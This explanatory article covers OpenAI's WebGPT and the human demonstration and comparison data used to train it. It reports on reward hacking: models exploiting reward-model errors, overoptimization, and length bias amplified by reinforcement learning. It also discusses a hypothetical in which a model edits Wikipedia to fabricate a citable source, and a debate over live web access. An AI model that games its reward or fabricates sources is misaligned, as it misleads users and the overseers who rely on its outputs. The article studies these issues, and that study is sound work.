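# OpenAI's WebGPT project and its human demonstration and comparison data

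## What was WebGPT, and how did human data train it?

WebGPT was a research system that OpenAI published in December 2021. It answered open-ended questions in about a paragraph, after searching the web through a text-only browser and copying out passages to cite. The researchers started with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, which had already learned to predict text from the internet, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on this one task. For this training, contractors first showed the model how to research a question with the browser, and later compared pairs of answers that models had written.

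GPT-3 could write fluently about almost anything, but some of what it wrote was false. When OpenAI announced WebGPT, it said that such models tend to "hallucinate" information when a task requires obscure knowledge. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and one of the four researchers who led the project, told Robin Chauhan on the podcast *TalkRL* that language models know a vast amount but will produce plausible-sounding nonsense if given the wrong prompt. The usual remedy is to have people mark a model's answers as good or bad, but readers often cannot tell which answers are nonsense. Jacob Hilton, another of the four, said in an interview for Chris Patrick's *AI Safety Concepts Writeup* that if people cannot tell whether an answer is true, they cannot give the right feedback, and the model keeps making the same mistakes. The team added citations so that a contractor who knew nothing about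 a topic could still check whether the quoted passage supported the sentence.

### Where the idea came from

Schulman traced part of the idea to World of Bits, an early OpenAI project in which software agents tried to operate a web browser from the pixels on the screen. It came too early, and OpenAI abandoned it for some years. Better language models made it worth another try, because they handle text well and text carries most of a web page's information. GPT-3's trouble with facts was a second reason. The team began with TriviaQA, a dataset of short trivia questions, to see whether web search would raise the model's accuracy. Schulman told Chauhan that this worked fairly easily, so they moved on to long answers. In *WebGPT*, the 2021 paper that describes the system, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues thank the AI safety researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano for suggesting the project,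 and Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, for suggesting work on factual inaccuracy.

Hilton had a longer-term motive, which he described in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (Hilton, 2022). He argued that making current language models truthful is good practice for aligning artificial general intelligence, that is, for getting a far more capable system to do what people want. In both problems, simply training a model to win human approval will probably stop working once people can no longer judge the output well, and Hilton saw early signs of this with WebGPT. He told Patrick that "most of the benefit of WebGPT is practice".

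Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations of science, history, current events and other topics. The contractors had to judge detailed answers on subjects they did not necessarily know anything about. Some posts are not phrased as questions, so the team put a word in front of them. For example, "gravity" became "Explain: gravity".

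### One question from start to finish

One question that Nakano and colleagues picked at random from ELI5 was why people decided that certain words were "bad". To answer such a question, the model works from text rather than seeing web pages as a person would. The text contains the question, a summary of the model's past actions, the part of the current page at the cursor, and some other information. The model must respond with one command from a fixed list.

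| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Microsoft's Bing search engine and shows the results |
| Clicked on link | Opens the link with a given number |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where a given text occurs |
| Quote | Saves a passage from the current page as a reference |
| Scrolled down, Scrolled up | Moves one, two or three steps through the page |
| Top, Back | Returns to the top of the page, or to the previous page |
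| End: Answer | Stops browsing and starts the answer |
| End: Nonsense, End: Controversial | Stops browsing and gives no answer |

The software carries out the command and writes a new block of text, which is all the model can see when it chooses its next command. It can no longer see anything it read earlier, except what the summary records. If the model produces anything other than a valid command, the software ignores it but still counts it toward the model's action limit.

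The Quote command saved contractors most of the work of judging the answer later. The software checked that the passage occurred on the page, ignoring differences of case and spacing, then stored it with the page's title and domain name. The model therefore could not invent a quotation, though it could still choose a bad source or misread a good one.

Browsing stops when the model ends it, when the actions run out (the limit was 100 in the main evaluations) or when the saved quotes reach a maximum total length. If at least one quote was saved, the model then receives the question and the numbered quotes and writes an answer that cites them. For the question about bad words, it had gathered five quotes, three from one Vermont Public Radio page, one from a University of Virginia news site and one from the website of Babbel, the language-learning company.

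The team also made it harder for the model to copy a ready-made answer. The software removed all search results and links that led to Reddit or Quora. It also withheld any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question, or with the dataset's answer if there was one.

Contractors used a graphical version of the same browser, with nearly the same information and commands. The main difference was that they did not see the summary of past actions, because they could remember what they had done.

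### Why the team needed two kinds of data

A pretrained language model could not have used this browser because it would not have known the format of a valid command. The team also couldn't expect it to have learned how to do research from its training text. Schulman told Chauhan that the web is full of finished essays and conversations but has little that shows how a person carries out a process of many steps. So the team recorded contractors as they researched and answered questions. These recordings, called demonstrations, taught the model the commands, as well as what to search for, which passages to keep and when to stop.

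A model that learns from demonstrations is rewarded for doing what the contractor did, whether or not that produced a good answer, and Nakano and colleagues thought it unlikely to get far beyond human performance this way. For comparisons, a contractor reads two answers to the same question and judges which is better, or that they are equally good, regardless of whether either resembles what a person would have written. The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons, and used both in four training methods.

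The first training method was behavior cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning. Each step in a demonstration became a training example, with the text of the browser state as the input and the contractor's command as the correct output. The resulting model was the starting point for the other three methods.

The second method was to train a reward model, which is a model that predicts contractors' preferences. The team took the behavior-cloned model, removed the final layer (the part that turns its internal state into a choice of words) and trained it to read a question and an answer with references and give back a single number, the reward r. The difference between two rewards fixes the predicted preference:

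P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5. The gap is one point, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a contractor will prefer A about 73% of the time. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of two points gives about 88%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score would not change them.

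Training adjusts the scores to fit the comparisons by reducing a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the contractor's actual choice. In this example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the contractor chose A and about 1.31 if the contractor chose B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses them. The team counted a tie as half a vote for each answer. The penalty for a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal, so ties pull scores together.

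### Two ways to use the reward model

A model that scores answers can stand in for the contractors, who are slow and expensive. The team used one for reinforcement learning and best-of-n.

In reinforcement learning, the model practises on new questions, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The team used proximal policy optimization, an algorithm Schulman had invented. Each episode included both browsing and writing, and the reward model's score came at the end. Writing the answer accounted for slightly more of the variation in the score than browsing did, and it took far fewer steps. The team therefore had the model write 15 extra answers from the same quotes after each episode, which roughly halved the number of episodes that training needed.

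The reward model only approximates what contractors prefer, and Schulman told Chauhan that a model in training will find and exploit the reward model's errors. To limit this, the team subtracted a KL penalty from the reward. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in this case how far the model in training has moved from the behavior-cloned model it started from. For each token (a word or piece of a word) the new model writes, one divides the probability the new model gave it by the probability the old model would have given it, then takes the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the new model's own output. The penalty is close to zero while the model still behaves as the contractors taught it, and grows if the model drifts into strange behavior.

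In WebGPT the penalty was mild. The team multiplied the divergence by 0.02 and stopped training the largest model when the divergence reached about 12 nats per episode (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms), which made the penalty about a quarter of a reward point. Stopping early therefore also helped keep the model close to its starting point.

Later work has clarified how optimizing too hard against an imperfect reward model can make the true result worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, trained a second reward model on its labels, and tracked the gold score while they optimized against the second model. This let them study the problem without paying for new human comparisons. A KL penalty does not always prevent it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that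 when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls off slowly, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty and be no more useful than the one it started from.

Best-of-n, also known as rejection sampling, is much simpler. The system answers the same question n times, the reward model scores every answer, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The team tried 4, 16 and 64 answers. The method needs no further training, but it uses more computing power per question because every attempt includes its own browsing.

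### What worked, and how much the data mattered

Best-of-64, the simpler method, improved on behavior cloning more than reinforcement learning did. At 175 billion parameters, the largest of the three model sizes, people preferred best-of-64 answers to those of the plain behavior-cloned model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning. Under the preference formula, these rates correspond to gaps of about 0.75 and 0.32 points, so best-of-64 gained more than twice as much. Combining the two methods offered little improvement over best-of-64 alone. The team left reinforcement learning out of its main evaluations, and the best WebGPT model used only behavior cloning and best-of-64. Contractors preferred that model's answers to the demonstrators' own slightly more than half the time.

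Nakano and colleagues offered several possible reasons. Sixty-four attempts use more computing power than one, which may itself help. The web is also unpredictable, so a model that makes many attempts can visit many more sites, and the reward model can pick among the results once the attempts are finished. The reward model was trained mostly on answers produced by behavior cloning and best-of-n, so it may have been less likely to overrate answers of that kind than those of a model trained with reinforcement learning. And reinforcement learning has many settings to tune, while best-of-n has hardly any. To explain why combining the two methods added so little, the team noted that both optimize for the same imperfect score, and that reinforcement learning makes a model's attempts less varied, so best-of-n has less to choose from.

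These explanations are plausible, but the team did not test them separately, and the comparison does not show how well reinforcement learning works in general. The team closed much of the gap it had first seen between reinforcement learning and the behavior-cloned baseline by carefully tuning the baseline.

The team also measured the effect of more human data by training on different fractions of each dataset. To reduce the number of human judgments needed, they scored the results with a separate reward model. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised a model's score by about 0.13 points. Under the preference formula, this means people would choose the answers of the model with twice the data only about 53% of the time. Matching best-of-64 by adding demonstrations alone would take nearly six doublings, or more than fifty times as many demonstrations, if the trend continued far beyond the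 range the team measured.

Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%, or roughly two more correct predictions in every hundred pairs. Doubling the size of the models helped less than doubling the data, adding about 0.09 points to the score and 0.4% to the accuracy, though these trends were noisier. More data of either kind would thus have improved the results, but each further gain of the same size would have cost twice as much as the last.

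### The dispute over live web access

WebGPT browsed the real web during training as well as in use. Nakano and colleagues wrote that a model able to fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer, and that reinforcement learning would probably reward this if the model happened to try it, even though no contractor had demonstrated it. They judged the actual risk very low because the browser could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and the model seemed far too weak to get around those limits. They wanted a higher burden of proof for more capable models and suggested tripwire tests to catch exploitative behavior early.

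This did not satisfy everyone, and commenters on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers publish and debate, argued sharply about it under Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), which listed WebGPT among OpenAI's alignment research. (Hilton added a note in March 2026 that many of the post's claims about OpenAI no longer hold.) The main critic accepted that GPT-3 with a browser was not dangerous but objected to the direction of the work. The critic argued that training on the open internet rewards a model for acting as an agent where its actions can have permanent effects and are hard for people to supervise, and that a successful project would encourage others to do the same.

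Hilton had already answered a version of this in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. He argued that as models become more capable, they need less access to the outside world to do harm, so only very heavy restrictions would make anyone safer, and those would greatly hinder research. He preferred to meet the risks early, while the stakes were low, and to build the habit of assessing them. But he thought that training models on tasks that require real-world side effects called for careful thought beforehand.

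The critic replied that the burden of confinement was a poor reason to give up on it, and that partial restrictions might still help, for instance by making it harder for a model to learn how to manipulate people. Another commenter, who had advised the team on the question early on, agreed with Hilton. This commenter argued that a model clever enough to be dangerous with web access would probably be dangerous without it, and that weaker models with more freedom to act are safer than stronger models kept confined.

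The team has the better case about WebGPT itself, because the system's commands allowed little besides reading and its best model used no reinforcement learning. But the critic worried mainly about what would come after WebGPT, and the safety of one weak, read-only system does not show that its successors would be safe.

### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

Hilton told Patrick that he spent the first half of 2022 working on a chatbot version of WebGPT that people could talk to as if by text message. When he left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, he handed the chatbot to Schulman. It eventually became ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on November 30, 2022.

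Schulman gives a similar but more detailed account in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. He said that after the first WebGPT, it was clear the next version should be conversational, because people want to ask follow-up questions and the model sometimes has to ask for clarification. The team built it on GPT-3.5, a newer model that finished training in early 2022 and was good at helping with code. OpenAI's main effort at the time was a separate line of instruction-following models, and when the first versions of GPT-4 trained that way appeared later in the year, people forgot about chat for a while. Schulman's group kept working on it and eventually mixed the instruction and chat data together.

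The assistant could still browse the web for much of this time, but the team came to emphasize browsing less. According to Schulman, the new model already knew so much that browsing was no longer the most interesting thing about it.

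## Who produced the data, and under what conditions?

Fifty-six people made the demonstrations and comparisons that trained WebGPT. According to Nakano and colleagues, the team first hired ten freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for contract work, who supplied about 25% of the data. It then brought in Surge AI, a new data-labeling company, whose 46 contractors supplied the rest. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, had announced the company in a blog post, *Surge* (2020), in which he complained of waiting months for labels at large technology companies and promised "an elite workforce you can trust". Nakano and colleagues thanked 35 of the 56 contractors by name.

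### Five people did half the work

The top five contractors supplied about half of the data. On average, each of them contributed about 10%, and each of the other 51 about 1%. A person who made ten times as many comparisons had roughly ten times the influence on how the reward model learned to score answers. The team did not publish separate figures for demonstrations and comparisons, so the top five may have contributed more to one than to the other.

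A small group gives the model a clearer signal, because people who have done hundreds of comparisons know the instructions well and tend to apply them consistently. But the reward model cannot separate the team's standards from the habits of a contractor who did many comparisons. If one of the five favored confident answers, the model would have learned to score those answers higher. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so such differences could have affected the model.

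The same worry applies to testing, because the team compared WebGPT's answers with the demonstrators' answers using the same procedure that had produced the training data. A shared quirk could have raised the model's results. In a somewhat reassuring second test, new contractors who did not know the detailed instructions preferred WebGPT's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. However, they might not have picked the same answers from a batch of 64.

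Where the contractors came from could also have affected the model's answers. Nakano and colleagues collected 64 answers from the behavior-cloned model to the question "What does a wedding look like?" Twenty included the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. They listed the contractors' viewpoints as one possible influence, along with GPT-3's training text, internet search data and the research team itself. But they did not publish the contractors' countries, so readers cannot judge how much the contractors' viewpoints influenced the answers.

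### Training and pay

The tasks were difficult, and most contractors had at least an undergraduate degree. The team gave them a video and a detailed instruction document for each kind of task. Prospective contractors completed a paid trial lasting a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand. Nakano and colleagues did not say how many people failed the trial.

The WebGPT team paid its contractors by the hour instead of by the task. Paying by the task rewards people for rushing. In a later project, *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) paid experts $3.25 to compare two answers and explain their choice. The experts reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question, which works out to $13 an hour for the fastest and $6.50 for the slowest. Hourly pay removes this penalty for being careful, though it also gives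 people less reason to work quickly. It was a sensible choice for WebGPT because contractors could easily have saved time by skimming the references.

The WebGPT team did not publish its contractors' pay rate, though some other projects have published theirs. *Mind2Web* (2023), a dataset of people carrying out tasks on websites, paid workers an estimated $10.10 an hour, with Ohio's minimum wage in mind. *KIWI* (2024), which needed people with research experience in language processing, paid an average of $25 an hour. WebGPT's contractors did skilled work, but the paper does not show which of these figures their pay was closer to.

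### How contractors made demonstrations

The instructions for demonstrations emphasized relevant, coherent answers supported by trustworthy references. Contractors who compared answers used very similar criteria, so both kinds of data trained the model toward much the same qualities.

The contractors' browser closely matched the model's, which matters for behavior cloning. If a contractor followed a link because of a photograph that the model could not see, the model would learn to copy the choice without the information behind it.

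The model's summary of past actions did not fully make up for its lack of memory. The contractors could remember what earlier pages said, so some of their choices probably depended on text that the model could no longer see.

The model could scroll two or three steps with one command, which saved actions. People are used to scrolling one step at a time, so the team gave contractors only the single step. The software then merged repeats, so three scrolls down in a row became one command to scroll down three steps.

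Nakano and colleagues printed one demonstrator's answer to the question about "bad" words. The demonstrator had saved one passage from a psychology website and two from Dictionary.com. They wrote that there is little evidence that a word does harm by itself, then gave the history of two slurs. They mistakenly wrote that a racist comparison dates back "hundreds of centuries", which would mean at least 20,000 years, long before writing existed. The phrase came word for word from Dictionary.com. The demonstrator had followed the instructions, because the claim had a reference and the source looked trustworthy.

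### How much data, and how much work

The questions for 92% of the demonstrations and 98% of the comparisons came from ELI5. The team added a few from other sources to increase variety and to experiment.

| Source of questions | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | 5,711 | 21,068 |
| ELI5 fact-check: requests to check each claim in a model's answer | 67 | 185 |
| TriviaQA | 143 | 134 |
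| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (grade-school science), harder set | 43 | 84 |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge, easier set | 83 | 77 |
| Written by people trying out the model | 162 | 0 |
| **Total** | **6,209** | **21,548** |

The answers in the comparisons came from models, mostly of the largest size, that the team had trained in different ways. The team had collected many of the comparisons to test its settings and reused them to avoid wasting data. It used about 16,000 comparisons to train the final reward models and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation.

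Nakano and colleagues did not publish the total hours worked, but they gave average times of around 15 minutes for a demonstration and 10 minutes for a comparison. These allow a rough estimate:

- 6,209 demonstrations × 15 minutes ≈ 1,550 hours
- 21,548 comparisons × 10 minutes ≈ 3,600 hours

The total is about 5,150 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work for one person, excluding the time contractors spent learning the tasks. If the top five contractors did half of it, they averaged about 500 hours each, or roughly three months full time, and the others averaged about 50 hours each.

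By the same estimate, doubling the 16,000 training comparisons would have taken about 2,700 more hours, for a small gain in the reward model's accuracy. Labeling tasks are usually much quicker than these comparisons. The team did not see a straightforward way to break its tasks into much simpler ones, but thought doing so was a promising direction for future research.

### What contractors thought of the job

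The team surveyed contractors three times, once about demonstrations and twice about comparisons. Contractors rated how strongly they agreed that the instructions were clear, the task was enjoyable and engaging, the task was repetitive, the pay was fair, and they were glad to have done it. Each statement received 41 ratings in total. The vast majority of respondents said they enjoyed the task, were paid fairly and were glad they had done it, though a significant minority found it repetitive.

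These results probably make the job look better than it was. The team surveyed only people who had completed at least 32 tasks, which would take more than five hours for comparisons and eight for demonstrations. This excluded anyone who left during the trial or soon afterward, the people most likely to have disliked the work or the pay. The respondents were also answering the people who gave them work, and Nakano and colleagues did not say whether the survey was anonymous. The team also asked what shortcuts contractors had found to finish tasks more quickly, but people have an obvious reason not to tell an employer about those, and the team did not publish the replies.

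The 41 ratings came from fewer than 41 people, possibly as few as 14, because some contractors answered in more than one round and the team counted every rating equally. Still, some contractors called the work repetitive, so they did not all tell the team what it wanted to hear. The survey is reasonable evidence that the people who stayed were content, but it provides little evidence about the rest.

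### The comparisons OpenAI released

OpenAI released 19,578 comparisons, about 91% of the total. These were all the ones that the team had marked as suitable for training reward models by the end of the project. Each comparison is a pair of records, one for each answer, with the same fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Question | The text, the dataset it came from and an ID number |
| Quotes | The passages saved while browsing, with page titles and domains |
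| Answer | The final answer, by a model or a person |
| Tokens | The question, quotes and answer in the form the reward model reads |
| Score | A number from −1 to 1 for how strongly the contractor preferred this answer |

The two scores in a pair always add up to zero. If the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, the contractor preferred the answer with 0.5. Two zeros mean a tie. WebGPT's reward model used only the sign of the score, so it treated slight and strong preferences alike. Researchers who use the release can try to learn from the strength of the preference too.

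The fields do not identify who made each comparison, so outsiders cannot check whether the five busiest contractors had unusual preferences. They also omit the contractors' written comments. Xu and colleagues could study some of these comments because the WebGPT team, particularly Hilton, shared further evaluation data with them.

Nakano and colleagues did not announce a release of the demonstrations. In *WebCPM*, Qin, Cai and colleagues (2023) complained that WebGPT's interface, dataset and models were all unavailable. The comparisons were public, but the complaint was fair about the demonstrations, which they needed to study how people search. They built a similar browser, paid 23 people to answer questions in Chinese, had eight inspectors check the work, and released 5,500 recorded searches. On average, a person took 22.9 actions, sent 2.5 search queries and opened 3.3 pages for each question.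 The inspectors removed a quarter of what they received when they checked the searches and saved passages, which suggests that good demonstrations are hard to produce even for people experienced with search engines.

Other researchers have used the released comparisons to train reward models, which predict human preferences. Xu and colleagues excluded ties and trained several models that matched the human choice about 60% of the time on pairs of WebGPT's own answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained one for *A Long Way to Go*, a study of answer length, and it reached 61.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both groups used models far smaller than WebGPT's largest, which may have learned more from the same data. But Singhal and colleagues also found that, for most of the training pairs, their model's scores for the two answers stayed close throughout training, so it seems to have learned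 little from much of the data.

The comparisons are less useful as a test of general knowledge. Yu, Qiu and Fu (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning*, gave the first 100 questions to a chatbot before and after further training, and used the higher-scoring WebGPT answer to each question as the reference answer. They saw no clear improvement and concluded that the dataset could not be used to tell the two versions apart. Their own example casts doubt on this conclusion. When asked which government department the Met Office, Britain's weather service, joined in July 2011, the retrained chatbot named a department, while the original gave only general facts about the Met Office. Yu and colleagues nevertheless judged both answers accurate and satisfactory.

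## How did contractors judge factual accuracy?

Nakano and colleagues asked contractors whether an answer's claims were supported, either by a reliable reference or by common knowledge. They did not require contractors to research independently whether the claims were true, because they thought this would be difficult and subjective.

Contractors often knew little about the subject of a question, and Schulman told Chauhan that judging the answers would have been really hard without citations. Even with a search engine, it often takes expertise to tell whether a technical claim is right. It is also easier to define whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true. Two people who check the same quoted passage are more likely to agree than two people who research a vague claim separately and may read different pages. A reward model can also learn from fewer judgments when they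 are more consistent. Nakano and colleagues noted that Donald Metzler and others had already suggested using references this way.

Contractors accepted a claim if a reference supported it or it was common knowledge, so a false claim could pass and a true one could fail. For example, one demonstrator wrote that a racist comparison dates back "hundreds of centuries", and the claim passed because the demonstrator had a source for it. A model trained on these judgments therefore learns to write claims it can cite.

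Contractors still had to decide what makes a source reliable, which claims are obvious enough to need no support, and how much weight to give accuracy relative to qualities such as coherence. OpenAI called these difficult judgment calls. People will make them differently. For example, a chemistry graduate may treat something as common knowledge that a historian would want a reference for. OpenAI doubted that the model had picked up much of the nuance in these judgments, since it still made basic errors.

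### The comparison procedure

The team designed seven steps for comparing two answers:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not get an answer. A flag ends the comparison.
2. Read the first answer, along with the passages it cites.
3. Judge how far each source behind the answer can be trusted.
4. Mark each claim with its level of support and its relevance to the question.
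5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, coherence, and the usefulness of the information at each level of support.
7. Weigh everything up and give a final rating for overall usefulness.

The ratings in the last two steps used a five-point scale: "A much better", "A better", "Equally good", "B better" and "B much better". For the final rating, the team told contractors to use their best judgment but gave them a rough order of priority. Unsupported information mattered most, followed by whether the answer dealt with the core question, and then whether it offered other helpful information, even if that information did not answer the question directly. Coherence and citation errors ranked fourth. Irrelevant information ranked last, though it could matter more in extreme cases.

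For most of the project, contractors had to complete the full procedure in only 10% of comparisons. In the rest, they could skip everything but the final rating. Toward the end, the team removed the question flags because it felt contractors were overusing them, and began to require ratings for unsupported information and coherence in every comparison. Most of the final ratings therefore probably came from comparisons in which contractors did not have to check the answers claim by claim. The average of 10 minutes per comparison suggests that contractors usually read with some care, but Nakano and colleagues did not say how often contractors did the optional steps.

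### An example: the "bad" words question

The model's and the demonstrator's answers about why people decided that certain words were "bad" can illustrate the steps. This illustration is not a contractor's rating.

The model cited two of its five quotes, both from a Vermont Public Radio page that features a professor of cognitive science, which a contractor would probably trust. The answer's opening point, that everyone learns not to use some words in public, is common knowledge. Its two main claims are that there is no single explanation, because each word has its own history, and that "bad" words tend to concern things people avoid discussing or to insult people for traits such as religion or skin color. The quoted passages support both claims almost word for word. The last sentence, about people swearing when they feel strong emotions, also has support but is less relevant.

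The demonstrator relied on a psychology website and Dictionary.com, which a contractor would probably trust too. These sources support most of the claims, including the false one about "hundreds of centuries". A strict contractor might mark one claim as weakly supported because it goes slightly beyond its source. The demonstrator wrote that the adjective "savage" is not offensive when it describes acts of violence, but Dictionary.com only approves of using it for a lion tearing an antelope apart.

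The two answers barely differ on unsupported information, the top priority. The model's answer does better on the core question because it gives a general reason why words become taboo, while the demonstrator's is mostly about the law and two slurs. The demonstrator's answer offers more history, but the model's is easier to follow. A final rating of "Better" for the model seems fair, though a contractor who valued the history might reasonably choose "Equally good". The false date would count against the demonstrator's answer only if the contractor happened to notice it.

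Criteria other than factuality may often have decided which answer contractors preferred. Xu and colleagues analyzed 50 written explanations from WebGPT's contractors and 50 from experts who had compared answers in their own fields. The experts mentioned factuality 36 times and the contractors only 20, even though the WebGPT team had put unsupported information first among its criteria. Xu and colleagues attributed the difference to the contractors' lack of expertise. Another explanation may be that when a model writes from quoted passages, both answers usually pass the support check, so contractors have to choose on other grounds. The counts don't show which explanation is right, because the two groups judged different questions.

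### Why training used only the final rating

The reward model learned only from the final ratings, and Nakano and colleagues merged "much better" with "better" before training. They tried training the model to predict some of the contractors' other annotations as well, in case this helped it predict which answer people would prefer, but its accuracy did not improve significantly.

Schulman told Chauhan that this was frustrating, and that other projects had found the same. He said raters went through a process that might take half an hour, and "you only use one bit of information" from it. He thought it should be possible to do better, but the simple method had proved hard to beat.

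Chauhan asked whether the model had too little of the extra feedback to learn from, and Schulman did not settle on a cause. The optional steps may be part of the explanation, since they would have left many comparisons without the extra annotations. The final rating also reflects much of what the other ratings measure. The reward model had to learn what contractors valued from thousands of overall verdicts. If an answer lost because of one unsupported sentence, the training data did not identify that sentence.

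The instructions also kept growing as the team added advice for awkward cases, and Schulman thought such manuals were becoming unwieldy. He saw promise in the approach behind Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. DeepMind had people judge one aspect of a response at a time, trained a separate reward model for each rule, and combined the models at the end.

### How often contractors agreed

To check the quality of the comparisons, the researchers completed about 100 themselves and gave the same ones to every contractor. In the final measurement, contractors agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with one another 73% of the time. If one person chose "Equally good" and the other preferred an answer, the researchers counted this as half an agreement.

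These figures need a baseline, because people who rate at random will often agree. Suppose two people each choose a tie with probability t, and otherwise pick either answer with equal probability. They both choose a tie with probability t², which counts as full agreement. All other outcomes are worth half on average: a tie against a preference counts as half by the team's rule, and two random preferences match half the time. The expected agreement is therefore

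t² + ½(1 − t²) = ½ + ½t²

Guessing would produce 50% agreement with no ties, or 52% if people chose a tie a fifth of the time. The contractors' 73% agreement was a little under halfway between guessing and perfect agreement.

The 73% agreement rate also gives an estimate of how often contractors were wrong, if we ignore ties and assume that one answer in each pair is better and that contractors make mistakes independently. If each picks the better answer with probability p, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 73% when p is about 84%, so roughly one rating in six would be wrong. The estimate is rough because some pairs are easy to judge and others have no clear winner.

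Experts do not necessarily agree with each other more than WebGPT's contractors did. Xu and colleagues measured agreement among their experts using Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. The WebGPT contractors' 73% agreement rate corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45, although the two projects used different questions and only WebGPT allowed ties. Xu and colleagues did not regard disagreement as a sign of bad judgment. People can notice the same strengths and weaknesses in two answers and still weigh them differently.

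The contractors agreed with the researchers about as often as with one another, so they had probably not developed a shared standard of their own. But this agreement does not show that their judgments of fact were correct, because researchers and contractors who follow the instructions will all accept an error if it appears on a page that looks trustworthy.

### Two tests against human answers

The team tested its best model on ELI5 questions in two ways, counting ties as half a win in both.

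| | Against demonstrators | Against Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers | Written by contractors using the text-based browser | Highest-voted answer in the ELI5 dataset |
| Instructions | The detailed comparison procedure | About a page, given to new contractors |
| WebGPT's citations | Shown | Removed |
| How to check facts | See whether references support the claims | Use a search engine |
| WebGPT preferred | 56% | 69% |

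For the Reddit test, the team worried that its detailed criteria might not match what ordinary users want, and that citations would reveal which answer came from WebGPT, since Reddit answers rarely have them. The new contractors rated accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness. They were told to look up any claim they did not find obvious, which required the independent research that the detailed procedure avoided. Because some questions were old, an answer counted as accurate if it had been true at any time in the past 10 years. For example, Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all acceptable answers to a question about the current US president.

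Nakano and colleagues considered the test against demonstrators more meaningful, for four reasons:

- **Fact-checking.** Both answers came with references, and it is hard to assess accuracy without them.
- **Objectivity.** Detailed instructions make it clearer why people chose one answer over another, and make their choices more consistent.
- **Blinding.** WebGPT and the demonstrators wrote in similar styles, while Reddit answers looked different even without citations. Some also contained links that contractors were not allowed to follow, which may have counted against them.
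- **Intent.** People go to ELI5 for original, simple explanations, which the team was not asking contractors to reward, and many questions there get only a few low-effort answers.

These are good reasons, but the 56% does not show that WebGPT was more accurate than the demonstrators. OpenAI described their factual accuracy as similar, so the advantage probably came mostly from other qualities. The demonstrators were also not experts on the questions and spent only about 15 minutes on each. Nakano and colleagues took the result as a sign that human feedback was essential, but they acknowledged that a model trained only on demonstrations might also beat the demonstrators by making fewer random mistakes.

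The 69% preference for WebGPT's answers over Reddit's is harder to interpret, because some of the Reddit answers are weak. The one to the question about "bad" words only recommends a podcast on swearing, and almost any real explanation would beat it. WebGPT still did much better than an earlier system by Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues, whose answers people preferred to Reddit's only 23% of the time, though that system used much less computing power.

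The result also does not show that judges preferred the model's answers because it could browse. Experts hired by Xu and colleagues preferred answers from a later version of GPT-3, which had no browser, to highly upvoted Reddit answers 62% of the time. This rate ranged from 90% in economics and law to 24% in history. The two studies used different questions and judges, so the seven-point difference between them does not measure how much browsing helped.

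### Did contractors prefer longer answers?

Schulman told Chauhan that random disagreement among raters worried him less than consistent biases. A large enough dataset can make up for noise, but if raters share a bias, the model will learn it even with more data. For example, he said, people often prefer longer answers, and models become very wordy unless the instructions tell raters to reward brevity. He was speaking about human feedback in general, but Singhal and colleagues later used the released WebGPT comparisons to study this length bias.

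Contractors preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one in those comparisons, choosing it 55.7% of the time. The reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on the data relied on length much more heavily. When they used it to score sets of eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and score was 0.72, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They found that the model's most confident predictions tended to favor the longer answer, even when the contractor had preferred the shorter one. The model learned little from most of the pairs, so a minority of easy ones, in which length predicted the winner, may have influenced it disproportionately.

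Reinforcement learning then made the bias worse, and the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. To see how much of the higher reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers into 20-token bands and compared scores within each band. Only 2% of the gain remained. This figure is uncertain because answers from before and after training overlapped little in length, but only 15% remained in a second run, where a stronger KL penalty kept answers shorter.

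They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to 156 tokens long. Simulated judges, built from OpenAI's models, preferred the resulting answers to those of the original model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers produced after training with the real reward model.

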